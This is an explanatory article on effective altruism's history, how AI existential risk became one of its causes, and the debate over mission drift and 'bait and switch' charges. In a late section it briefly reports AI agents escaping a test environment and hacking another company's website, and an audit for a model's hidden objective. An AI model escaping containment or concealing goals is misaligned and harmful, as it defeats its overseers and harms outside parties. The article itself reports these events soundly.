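# Effective altruism, AI existential risk and the movement's public image

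## What effective altruism is and how AI became one of its causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, then act on them, usually by giving money or choosing a career. It took shape in the late 2000s, largely among people who wanted to give more, and more effectively, to the world's poorest. Followers today work mostly on global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals and risks of global catastrophe, including pandemics and advanced AI. In a 2026 explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the philosopher Richard Chappell, a proponent of the movement, called catastrophic risk the most controversial of these causes.

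The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, describes it as a project rather than a set of moral commitments in *Effective Altruism*, an essay defending its approach. The project combines research into how to do the most good with action on the best guesses so far. The movement has no formal membership. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*, no organisation can officially affiliate and nobody keeps a register, so it is often unclear whose money or opinions count as the movement's.

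### The drowning child

Much of the moral case for effective altruism comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, and published it in 1972. The full text is in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*.

Singer starts from the premise, which he expects most people to grant, that it is bad when people suffer or die from lack of food, shelter or medical care. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's life. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten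 yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether many other people could help and do not. He concludes that someone who buys new clothes just to look smart, when the money could have fed a refugee, has done something wrong, whereas on the ordinary view they have only passed up a chance to be generous.

Singer's view that a stranger's distance is morally irrelevant became important later, because anyone who accepts it can also ask whether the stranger's species matters, or the century they will live in.

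### Philosophers, charity evaluators and rationalists

The movement grew out of three groups, one of which was a circle of philosophers at Oxford. Toby Ord had read Singer as a graduate student there and decided to give away most of his lifetime earnings. In a joint conference talk in 2016, Ord and MacAskill said they met in a college graveyard in the spring of 2009 and talked for five hours instead of the planned one. In November 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It started with 23 members and now has more than 11,000.

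MacAskill and Ben Todd followed it in 2011 with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation strongly emphasised "earning to give" in its early years, meaning taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Since about 2015 it has favoured careers in research, advocacy and policy.

Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a shared legal parent organisation before they could hire staff. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) recalled the vote on 5 December 2011 that named it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), over alternatives such as the Rational Altruist Community and the Evidence-based Charity Association. He had expected the name to stay on legal paperwork, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement. CEA now runs the main conferences,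 moderates the online forum and supports hundreds of local groups.

The charity evaluators came from American finance. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were part of a group of eight friends who wanted to know where to donate and found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 the two left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and started GiveWell, which estimates how many lives a charity saves or improves per dollar. At first GiveWell also looked at schooling for disadvantaged children in New York, but it dropped programmes in the United States because they could not match the best ones in poor countries. GiveWell reports that donors have since given more than $2.6 billion to the organisations and grants it recommended.

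The movement's largest funder also grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up their foundation and asked GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, this led to a joint venture called GiveWell Labs, which was free to investigate any cause anywhere and began investigating the risk of global catastrophes in 2013. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

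The rationalists were an online community of people who wanted to hold more accurate beliefs and get better at achieving their goals. They gathered around Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote from 2006, and LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, did early research on the problem. Ord introduced LessWrong's readers to GiveWell, and he later called the match a marriage made in heaven. Yudkowsky had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote, though he declines credit for coining the name.

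The philosophers brought poverty to the movement and the rationalists brought AI, but Oxford's philosophers also had their own worry about human extinction. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, an important source was a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher there, on the billions of happy lives that humanity could create by settling space and how much is lost if that future comes late. Derek Parfit, who supervised Ord's doctorate, had ended his book *Reasons and Persons* on a similar theme. Ord raised the subject with MacAskill at their first meeting in the graveyard, along with intestinal worms and the welfare of farmed animals, and MacAskill recalled thinking Ord was "literally insane". MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) counts Bostrom among the movement's philosophical parents and traces "speculative technology" separately, through the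 Berkeley institute.

### Comparing one cause with another

In effective altruism, a *cause area* is a broad problem that donors and workers can choose to address, such as global health or AI risk. *Cause neutrality* is the practice of choosing among these areas by how much good one can do in each, without prior loyalty to any of them.

MacAskill argues that personal attachment to a cause does not justify choosing it over one where we could do more good, a principle he calls cause-impartiality. He imagines a volunteer doctor with one working day left in a poor hospital. She can save an elderly man with prostate cancer by operating on him, or save two children with malaria by treating them. MacAskill thinks a personal attachment to the fight against prostate cancer would clearly not justify letting the children die, and he sees no relevant difference when someone is choosing where to donate.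 He also argues that favouring a cause for personal reasons is arbitrary. If a relative's death from prostate cancer gives a donor special reason to support work on that disease, it could also be a reason to support work on all cancers, or only on prostate cancer in people over 70, and nothing about the death settles which.

To apply cause neutrality, people need some way to compare malaria with factory farming or nuclear war. The usual method has three parts:

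- Scale: how many individuals the problem affects, and how badly.
- Neglectedness: how little money and effort already goes into it.
- Tractability: how much progress extra money or work would bring.

The value of an extra dollar is roughly the good that solving the whole problem would do, multiplied by the fraction of the problem the dollar would solve. Tractability and neglectedness are both ways of estimating that fraction, because money usually achieves more in an empty field than in a crowded one.

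Lead poisoning shows how this method of choosing causes works. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) estimates that lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year and that philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on it before the funder launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Malaria and tuberculosis, which have similar health burdens, received about a hundred times as much. There was also evidence that action works, since blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric.

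The same method can favor very different causes when people apply it to an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. MacAskill's examples are all-out nuclear war, extreme climate change and a man-made pandemic. Such events are improbable, but their scale is enormous, because they would kill everyone alive and prevent a future that might last hundreds of millions of years. Effective altruists judge *AI safety*, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, on the same basis, and for years very few people worked on it.

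In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten promising areas. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI risk came first and health in developing countries last. 80,000 Hours rated AI over a thousand times more promising, a gap of at least six points on a scale where each two points stood for a factor of ten. The ranking depended on baseline assumptions that readers could change in a quiz.

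A thousandfold gap is uncertain because nobody can check the estimated chance that a given research grant prevents an extinction, whereas GiveWell can check its estimates for malaria nets against trials and death rates. The comparison also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Coefficient Giving now puts considerably more weight on scale than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to predict. That seems likely to favour problems like AI, although the funder explained the change in general terms and gave housing policy as an example of where its early pessimism was wrong.

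*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument is that future people matter as much as present ones, there may be a great many of them, and what we do now can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. This extends Singer's argument about physical distance to distance in time. CEA distinguishes longtermism from effective altruism and notes that many people in the movement reject longtermism. Concern about AI doesn't depend on longtermism either, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive.

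### From 2007 to 2026

- **2007:** GiveWell begins full-time work.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens, and Giving What We Can launches.
- **2011:** 80,000 Hours and GiveWell Labs start. The December vote produces the name "effective altruism".
- **2015:** Singer and MacAskill each publish a popular book on the movement, to warm reviews.
- **2016:** 80,000 Hours ranks AI as the most pressing problem, and has done so ever since.
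- **2020:** Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.
- **2022:** MacAskill makes the case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future*. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, goes bankrupt.
- **2024:** A US judge sentences that founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison after his conviction for fraud.
- **2025:** In March 80,000 Hours announces that it will concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It keeps its older material on other causes online.
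- **2026:** In the autumn Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quits the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". His post draws more than 100 million views. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay in favour of a slowdown, and the movement's influence on AI policy is by now a matter of dispute in Washington.

The philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, recounts that in 2012 MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to earn to give. Bankman-Fried later said he had founded FTX to give away 99% of the wealth it made him. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund, whose focus areas included AI and "space governance", and by June it had made 262 grants and investments. A political action committee he had established spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who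 ran for Congress in Oregon on a platform of economic growth and pandemic preparedness and lost the Democratic primary. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic. The Future Fund's team resigned the month FTX collapsed.

### Three different accusations

People often conflate three criticisms of the movement's interest in AI. These criticisms concern different facts, so one can be true while another is false.

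*Mission drift* is the charge that the movement won support by fighting poverty and then moved away from it. MIT Technology Review made a similar claim in October 2022, a month before FTX failed, when it described longtermism as having moved from the fringes of the movement to its fore. The charge does not imply dishonesty, since people can change their minds in good faith. Testing it requires comparing what funders, organisations and members did in different years to see whether AI took resources from poverty work or grew alongside it.

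According to the *bait and switch* view, leaders already cared most about AI and used poverty to attract people they meant to convert. Growth in AI spending cannot establish this, because it does not show what leaders intended. The evidence has to come from what the founders wrote early on and what newcomers heard when they joined. This view is also hard to reconcile with mission drift, because leaders who planned the move to AI from the beginning did not drift into it.

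The charge of *manufactured fear* holds that the movement's donors paid for much of the alarm about AI among politicians, journalists and the public, and that the alarm would be far smaller without their money. The charge doesn't depend on the movement's charitable work, such as buying malaria nets. Many in the Trump administration regard effective altruism as a source of unfounded and exaggerated fears, according to The Standard, and they can point to personal ties. Karnofsky of GiveWell used to room with Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, one of Anthropic's founders. Amodei says he is not part of the movement. The relevant evidence is who funded which campaigns, and whether people with no link to that money worry about AI for reasons of their own.

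## The charge that it drifted from global poverty to AI

The journalist Dylan Matthews made an early, widely shared version of the charge in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews, who had previously written about people earning to give to global health charities, went that summer to the movement's conference, Effective Altruism Global, at a Google campus in Mountain View. He reported that the movement had begun as "mostly about fighting global poverty" and was becoming a way to fund computer science research that might prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He suggested that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

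Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, answered that the first people to adopt the view were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. This weakens the suggestion of professional self-interest but does not settle whether the movement's priorities had changed.

Later critics who made the same charge mostly admired the movement's early work. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) credits effective altruists with helping to reduce malaria deaths and raise childhood vaccination rates, and calls the "bed-nets phase" their finest hour. In an October 2026 editorial, The Economist called the movement's charitable roots "obviously praiseworthy" but warned that "as it has become stronger, EA has become stranger", and that concern for the distant future could starve good causes today. The Hindustan Times also ran the editorial,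 under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, the blogger strangecosmos, one of the first people to take Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, accuses the movement of betraying its founding belief in the equal value of every life.

### The argument step by step

These critics put the weight in different places, but their argument has roughly four steps:

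1. Effective altruists won public trust because they could show measurable results.
2. Nobody can measure the results of AI safety work in a comparable way.
3. The movement's attention moved from poverty to AI.
4. So trust that malaria nets earned now supports speculative work that has not earned it.

The argument could hold even if AI turned out to be very dangerous, because it is about whether effective altruists had earned trust for this kind of work.

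### Whether anyone can check the results

Malaria prevention is an example of the results critics have in mind. GiveWell calculated that in 2021 it directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication and so saved more than 36,000 lives, according to MIT Technology Review. That is about $5,200 a life. The magazine found accountability "significantly harder" in areas like AI. It cited the FTX Future Fund, which admitted on its website that many of its bets would fail but did not explain what success would look like.

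Quillette objects that the movement now has two standards of evidence. GiveWell had 37 full-time researchers, who worked about 50,000 hours a year and recommended only four top charities. Yet its co-founder Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would support work more than 90% likely to fail if its *expected value* was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky reasoned that a few enormous successes could justify many failures.

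For AI, people mostly have to estimate those probabilities by judgement. Quillette cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. It doubts that GiveWell would recommend a charity on evidence like that.

*My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball 2021) reprints a 2015 passage in which Matthews raised a related problem. Suppose a wizard asks for $10 to cast a spell that will save humanity from extinction. He is almost certainly lying, but if enough future lives are at stake, even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to justify paying him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that the case for AI safety does not rest on a very small chance of disaster.

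The contrast between poverty and AI is real, but the evidence on poverty is less solid than critics tend to imply. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, recount that Giving What We Can revised its estimate of how much good deworming pills do per dollar in 2012 because the underlying figures contained significant errors. One person they interviewed from the movement, discussing the cost of randomised trials and their often inconclusive results, said that "people have gotten tired of that level of rigour", though a single remark can't show how common that feeling was. The deworming case does show the advantage of measurable work, since other researchers could find the errors and correct them.

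Defenders of AI work reply that some serious problems cannot be studied with trials. Researchers can give nets to some villages and not to others, but they cannot compare a world that prepared for a pandemic with one that didn't. In a forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, an essay Matthews published in 2026, one participant pointed out that AI has not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. Quillette's examples support this reply. It praises the movement's investment in pandemic preparedness and takes nuclear war very seriously, but trials cannot measure success in either. Its objection to AI therefore has to be the narrower one that pandemics have happened and nuclear war has come close, whereas the case for AI risk relied on argument and forecasts.

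That objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's website. In September, according to The Economist, OpenAI scrapped plans to release a model that appeared too dangerous in testing. These events are evidence that the danger is real, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any particular safety grant reduces it.

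Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about that. One sceptic argued that AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. Another participant cited an experiment in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to the model's insides and training data had the means to find it, while a team that could only question the model failed. The sceptic compared such tests to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

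Early safety work may also have done harm. Effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to The Economist the extra competition has probably sped up AI's progress. How much malaria nets help is uncertain too, but hardly anyone doubts that they do help.

### Money, attention and reputation

The charge that effective altruism drifted to AI can mean that its money moved, that its attention moved or that its reputation changed. Each claim needs different evidence.

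MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to AI risk since its founding, and Quillette wrote of hundreds of millions. Neither article showed that funding for poverty fell. Funding for poverty can shrink as a share of the total while it grows in dollars, so both sides can cite correct figures for opposite conclusions. When the psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2023 about the emphasis on AI, MacAskill replied that most of the movement's money still went to global health.

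The evidence for drift is stronger for attention, meaning what leaders work on, whom conferences put on stage and which causes organisations promote. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls that Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk discussed an AI takeover on the main panel in 2015, and that most of the people he met talked to him about AI risk. At a 2015 conference, MacAskill spent five minutes trying to interest Musk in global poverty, without much success.

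People at a conference on a Google campus were probably more interested in AI than the movement as a whole, but leading figures have also moved towards it. Karnofsky left GiveWell and now works on AI safety at Anthropic. MacAskill said in 2022 that he had "definitely shifted in a more longtermist direction", and he has since founded a research group on preparing for AGI. Taillandier and colleagues also conclude that many of the movement's organisations shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk.

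The change may still have been smaller than it looked to Matthews. He admits that before the conference he thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". Some who joined around 2013 remember global catastrophes as already a core topic, so part of what surprised him may have been there without his knowing.

A movement's reputation depends on outsiders, so it can change even if its grants and its members' careers do not. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) describes a movement that has very different causes and is at the centre of a political dispute because of one of them, the fear of advanced AI. Such a dispute probably attracts more coverage than another successful delivery of bed nets. Matthews wrote in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022) that a few philosophers who gave away modest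 incomes had never seemed important enough to provoke much criticism, but a multibillion-dollar network with political ambitions did. Measuring a change in reputation would require surveys of people outside the movement and a count of press coverage over time. Quillette offers only a handful of hostile headlines, most of them from the weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

### Whether anyone broke a promise

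Critics who call the change a betrayal have to explain who made a promise, and to whom. Donors to GiveWell's charities seem to have little to complain about, since GiveWell still works only on global poverty and even strangecosmos thinks its standards are as high as ever. Money given to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2012 paid for nets, and the later interest in AI did not redirect it.

People who joined to fight poverty and persuaded others to join have a better case. strangecosmos helped run a university group in the mid-2010s that focused mainly on global poverty, and Giving What We Can originally asked members to give to charities for the world's poorest people. These people put time and credibility into a shared project, and some of its leaders then moved their own effort elsewhere. They could still fund bed nets themselves, but they lost company and support.

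Quillette is more concerned about the people who would have received the help. It argues that effective altruists choose neglected causes, so "there's nobody else to do the job if they step aside". *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (jefftk, 2015) notes that, to an outsider who thinks AI risk is nonsense, the movement seems to be wasting resources that could have bought bednets.

How much poor people lost from the shift to AI depends on where the money and work would otherwise have gone. Sam Bankman-Fried told a New Yorker reporter that he "never had a bed-nets phase", so probably much of the money he put into AI would never have bought nets. Poverty programmes more plausibly lost support from people who changed causes. The same reporter met long-standing members who did not feel the "gut punch" from AI that they felt from poverty, but were generally ready to defer to smart people who disagreed.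 If they did defer, some of their money and work may well have moved from poverty programmes to AI.

Defenders mainly answer that the promise was about a method. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a 2015 reply to Matthews, maintains that effective altruism has always been about challenging received wisdom and using evidence. If so, people who changed causes because of an argument were keeping that promise. The critics' best response is that the method changed too, since charities for the poor had to pass trials and AI projects did not. Karnofsky acknowledged a change in the same 2016 essay, writing that Open Philanthropy's principles were "very different" from those behind GiveWell. Taillandier and colleagues see a long-running conflict between two ideas of philanthropy, one that bets on disruptive breakthroughs and one that expects steady progress through technology, so on their account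 the movement never had one settled method.

Despite Karnofsky's openness, trust in the movement's global poverty work can still carry over to its AI work. Someone who hears that effective altruists have saved thousands of lives may assume that an AI grant has gone through similar checks.

The economist Elizabeth Scharpf argues that much of this credit belonged to other people. In a Fortune column, which the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* (2026), she points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed, work that won them the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. The first charity evaluators relied heavily on their findings, and Scharpf accuses Silicon Valley of using the result for "virtue-washing". She is right about who did the science, but her complaint applies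 equally to billionaires who buy bed nets and those who fund AI safety.

By 2026 effective altruists' forecasting record was also a reason to trust them on AI, separate from their work on bed nets. Matthews now writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than the people he had dismissed. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the movement's circles, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

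Matthews now works at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety, so he is not a neutral judge. But The Economist, in an editorial that calls the movement dangerous, also calls its record of predicting AI progress impressive. A good forecasting record is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but a weaker reason to think that a particular research grant will help, because someone can predict a problem correctly and still fund the wrong solution.

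### Who can take part

In 2022 some people inside the movement began to contrast an "EA 1.0", which ran from 2011 to 2021, with an "EA 2.0" that was just beginning. In the first period the public associated effective altruism with mosquito nets, money was scarce, and most committed members had ordinary jobs. In the second, AI was the best-known cause, money was plentiful, and many members worked for the movement's own organisations and tried to influence politics.

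The contrast reflected a worry about who could still take part. Almost anyone can understand a malaria net and pay for one, whereas AI research is open mainly to people with specialised skills. Donors also struggle to judge it. One product manager who built AI models said even they could not tell which AI safety charities were effective.

Others thought the contrast was too simple. Many people had found the early movement cold and calculating, or knew it only for its advice to get rich and donate. A student organiser suggested that the two descriptions fitted two groups in the movement at the same time, one drawn to trials and direct help and the other to theory.

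Small donors can also contribute to work on AI through pooled funds, such as the Longtermism Fund that Longview Philanthropy announced in 2022. But they have to rely on the judgement of the fund's managers, while people who give to malaria net charities can read GiveWell's estimates and look up the trials behind them.

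## The charge that poverty was a front for an earlier interest in AI

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, argued in Techdirt in April 2024 that effective altruism had cared about AI above all since its beginning, and that its founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. In the article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she recalled that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and 80,000 Hours both made AI a priority in 2016, and she disagreed with outsiders who saw this as "mission drift". Critics who accuse the movement of drift, unlike Weiss-Blatt, believe that its early work on poverty was sincere.

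Some leaders could have drifted toward AI while others deliberately hid an earlier interest in it, though no single leader could have done both. Crary, another harsh critic, writes that the movement originally focused on poverty and factory farming, and that longtermism came from "a conspicuous subset" of members, many of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### Gleiberman's two versions of the movement

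Weiss-Blatt relies heavily on Mollie Gleiberman, who was a PhD student at the University of Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argues that the movement has always had two versions under one name. The public version is Singer's, about giving to the world's poorest, and the "core" version, for leaders and committed members, is about AI and existential risk. The work is a peer-reviewed discussion paper that presents part of a longer study, though Weiss-Blatt calls it a dissertation.

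Gleiberman argues that effective altruism uses the same words to mean different things to the public and to the movement's core. To the public, impartiality means that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door, while to the core it means that people born in a million years matter as much as people alive now. "Doing good" can mean buying malaria nets or paying for a student to study machine learning. She argues that this shared vocabulary acts as a "credibility bridge" that leads recruits from nets to AI in small steps, and she calls this a deliberate strategy.

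Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum where several founders discussed their plans. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other. Her paper documents in detail what people wrote, but she has to infer their intentions from it.

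Her accusation is also milder than Weiss-Blatt's. She has "no doubt" that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good, and she accepts that its leaders disagree about many things, but she accuses them of obscuring their priorities. She is blunter in a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: doing transhumanism better* (2023), which calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits.

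It is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Its proponents can treat a leader's talk of poverty as the public version and talk of AI as revealing the core agenda, "hidden in plain sight" if the leader discusses it openly. But individual documents can still be checked for evidence that someone was interested in AI early on, expected recruits to change their minds, preferred to talk about poverty in public, or planned to mislead people. Only a plan to mislead would establish a bait and switch.

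### The founders and the Future of Humanity Institute

Toby Ord writes in the acknowledgements of *The Precipice* that he met Nick Bostrom in 2003, just after both had arrived in Oxford, and that he thinks Bostrom introduced him to existential risk that same day. By 2004 the two had written a paper together. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. Gleiberman found that the institute's staff page listed Ord in February 2007, the year he first proposed Giving What We Can on Felicifia. She also reports that Bostrom helped create Giving What We Can's first logo.

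These ties show that Ord knew about existential risk, and very likely cared about it, before he started an organisation to fight poverty. They are weak evidence that poverty was a pretext. The 2004 paper was about human enhancement, not AI. Ord was also preparing to give away most of his lifetime earnings, which would be a large sacrifice to make for a pretext. In 2011 the Giving What We Can pledge still covered only donations to fight poverty in developing countries, so donations to AI research did not count towards it.

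Other early figures were openly worried about AI. In a 2007 post on Felicifia, Carl Shulman, who later became one of the movement's most influential thinkers, wrote that after years of study he had concluded that the largest existential risk was an AI with badly specified goals. He urged utilitarians to put significant effort into studying it. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to the health measures used to compare charities, replied that he was inclined to agree but asked for a more rigorous discussion to show people, writing that when he forwarded Yudkowsky's essays, "their informality fails to impress". The exchange is good evidence of early interest in AI. It also suggests one innocent reason for leading with poverty, since sympathetic readers didn't yet have a case for AI risk that they thought would persuade others.

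Nick Beckstead is a better example for the critics. He helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can at Rutgers University in 2010 and co-founded CEA in 2012. In 2011 he won a Future of Humanity Institute essay competition with work from his doctorate on existential risk and global priorities. Longtermists now treat his 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, as a founding text. Yet according to Gleiberman, he presented himself in media appearances in 2010 and 2011 as focused on ending global poverty.

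So Beckstead's public image did differ from his research, and newspaper readers could not have guessed what he was writing about at Rutgers. But the organisation he was speaking about did work on poverty, and he did not conceal his research. The institute posted his prize essay online under his name. In 2013 he published "Preventing Human Extinction" with Peter Singer and Matt Wage, which an early *EA Handbook* reprinted in the same section as GiveWell's "Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas". His record shows an early interest in existential risk and perhaps a preference for talking to journalists about poverty. Showing that he planned to mislead would require evidence that he raised money for one cause in order to spend it on the other.

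### What MacAskill wrote in 2012

William MacAskill says he came to existential risk later than Ord. In 2022 he wrote that the thought of improving the lives of unknown future people had initially left him cold, and that his new book made the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. Both critics doubt this account because of his forum posts from 2012, when he still used the surname Crouch.

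On 4 June 2012 he commented in a Felicifia thread about donating to CEA. New effective altruists, he wrote, usually start out concerned about poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments for reducing existential risk and "often are convinced". He was describing a change in recruits' views, and he approved of it, but he did not suggest hiding from anyone that recruits often made it.

In his November 2012 LessWrong post *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, MacAskill asked readers to donate to the two organisations. He said that Giving What We Can worked on global poverty, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause that might have a high impact. He also reported a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, in which about a third (roughly nine people) planned to give to existential risk and 61% (roughly sixteen) to poverty. Readers therefore learned about the interest in existential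 risk from the appeal itself.

A reader replied that he thought existential risk research was the best use of money, and he worried that most of what the two groups raised would go to poverty or animals instead. MacAskill answered that it seemed "fairly common" for people who thought about effective altruism to end up rating existential risk as the most important cause, or one of them. Weiss-Blatt quotes this remark as evidence of the plan but leaves out what he added about future members, that "we'll have to wait and see".

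That context weakens the remark as evidence. MacAskill was trying to win over a donor who already cared about existential risk, so he had an obvious reason to emphasise how many members came round to it. He went on to say that a dollar given to 80,000 Hours would probably do more than a dollar's worth of good for existential risk alone. He was selling 80,000 Hours as a way to bring people to the cause, but he was predicting what they would conclude after hearing the arguments, and he did not claim to control the outcome.

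MacAskill's best-known line, that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation", answered a different worry from the same reader, the "poor meat eater problem". This is the idea that people saved from malaria will go on to eat factory-farmed meat, so saving them might cause more suffering than it prevents. MacAskill replied with a rough calculation. He supposed that the benefit to the person saved was N and the harm to animals 10N. But saving a life also speeds up technological progress by a tiny amount, and he thought that benefit might be 1,000N, because it lasts as long as humanity does, whereas factory farming should disappear within a few centuries. He concluded that it was "still a good thing" to save a life in the developing world.

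MacAskill added only afterwards, in brackets, that existential risk was far more important *if* you took the arguments about it seriously. Weiss-Blatt includes this condition when she first quotes the line but drops it in her conclusion, where she presents the line as an unqualified statement of what he believed.

Part of the missing context helps her case, however. In 2012 MacAskill was already judging malaria work by its effects at the end of civilisation, and he credited the reasoning to Bostrom's 2003 paper on settling space. He was therefore familiar with longtermist ideas, and his account ten years later seems at least simplified. He could still have found the argument interesting for years before reorganising his life around it.

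Several readers disagreed with him. One called the argument "purely speculative" and said he had given no evidence that the long-run effects outweighed the direct ones. Another doubted that treating malaria was the best way to speed up technology, and MacAskill answered that he didn't know. A third argument was about how many chickens an American eats. The critic had put the harm at 10,000 times the value of a human life, MacAskill calculated about 36, and the critic agreed that his own figure had been too hasty. Participants mostly argued about what does the most good and hardly discussed how to present the movement to newcomers.

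Ten days later, MacAskill answered more questions from donors in *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS*, on the same public website. Gleiberman cites that post too as an example of MacAskill treating existential risk as one of the movement's causes.

### Advice about the movement's public face

An older document, a 2011 exchange on the forum Felicifia, comes closest to a plan to mislead. A high-school student noticed that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A user called Utilitymonster answered that this was exactly right, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk) and direct resources there if an excellent opportunity appeared.

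This is advice to give different messages to different audiences, with a possible transfer of resources later. Gleiberman does not identify Utilitymonster but has good reason to think they were a leader in Giving What We Can, as they claimed. MacAskill and Ord posted on the same forum, and neither they nor other prominent members who talked to Utilitymonster questioned the claim.

Weiss-Blatt omits the first half of the exchange, in which Utilitymonster told the student that Giving What We Can was explicitly about poverty but High Impact Careers was not. Utilitymonster also said that hardcore members were heavily interested in existential risk, along with an estimated 10–15% of the general membership. So the adviser was disclosing the supposed secret to a teenager on an open forum. The estimate implies that most members did not share the interest.

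There is no sign that 80,000 Hours adopted the advice as policy. By May 2012 the causes section of its website had a page on the Future of Humanity Institute, and Gleiberman lists that page among her sources. A casual visitor might have missed it, but the organisation was not reserving the subject for insiders.

Yudkowsky was the most open about treating poverty as a means to another end. In 2013 he wrote on LessWrong that he valued the parts of effective altruism unrelated to existential risk only because they raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot". Some people in the movement evidently saw poverty work as a recruiting tool. But Yudkowsky didn't found Giving What We Can, GiveWell or CEA and could not decide their purpose, so his comment is good evidence of what he hoped to gain from them but much weaker evidence of why their founders started them. By 2015 he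 was arguing that only "sending money to Africa" could serve as the movement's public face.

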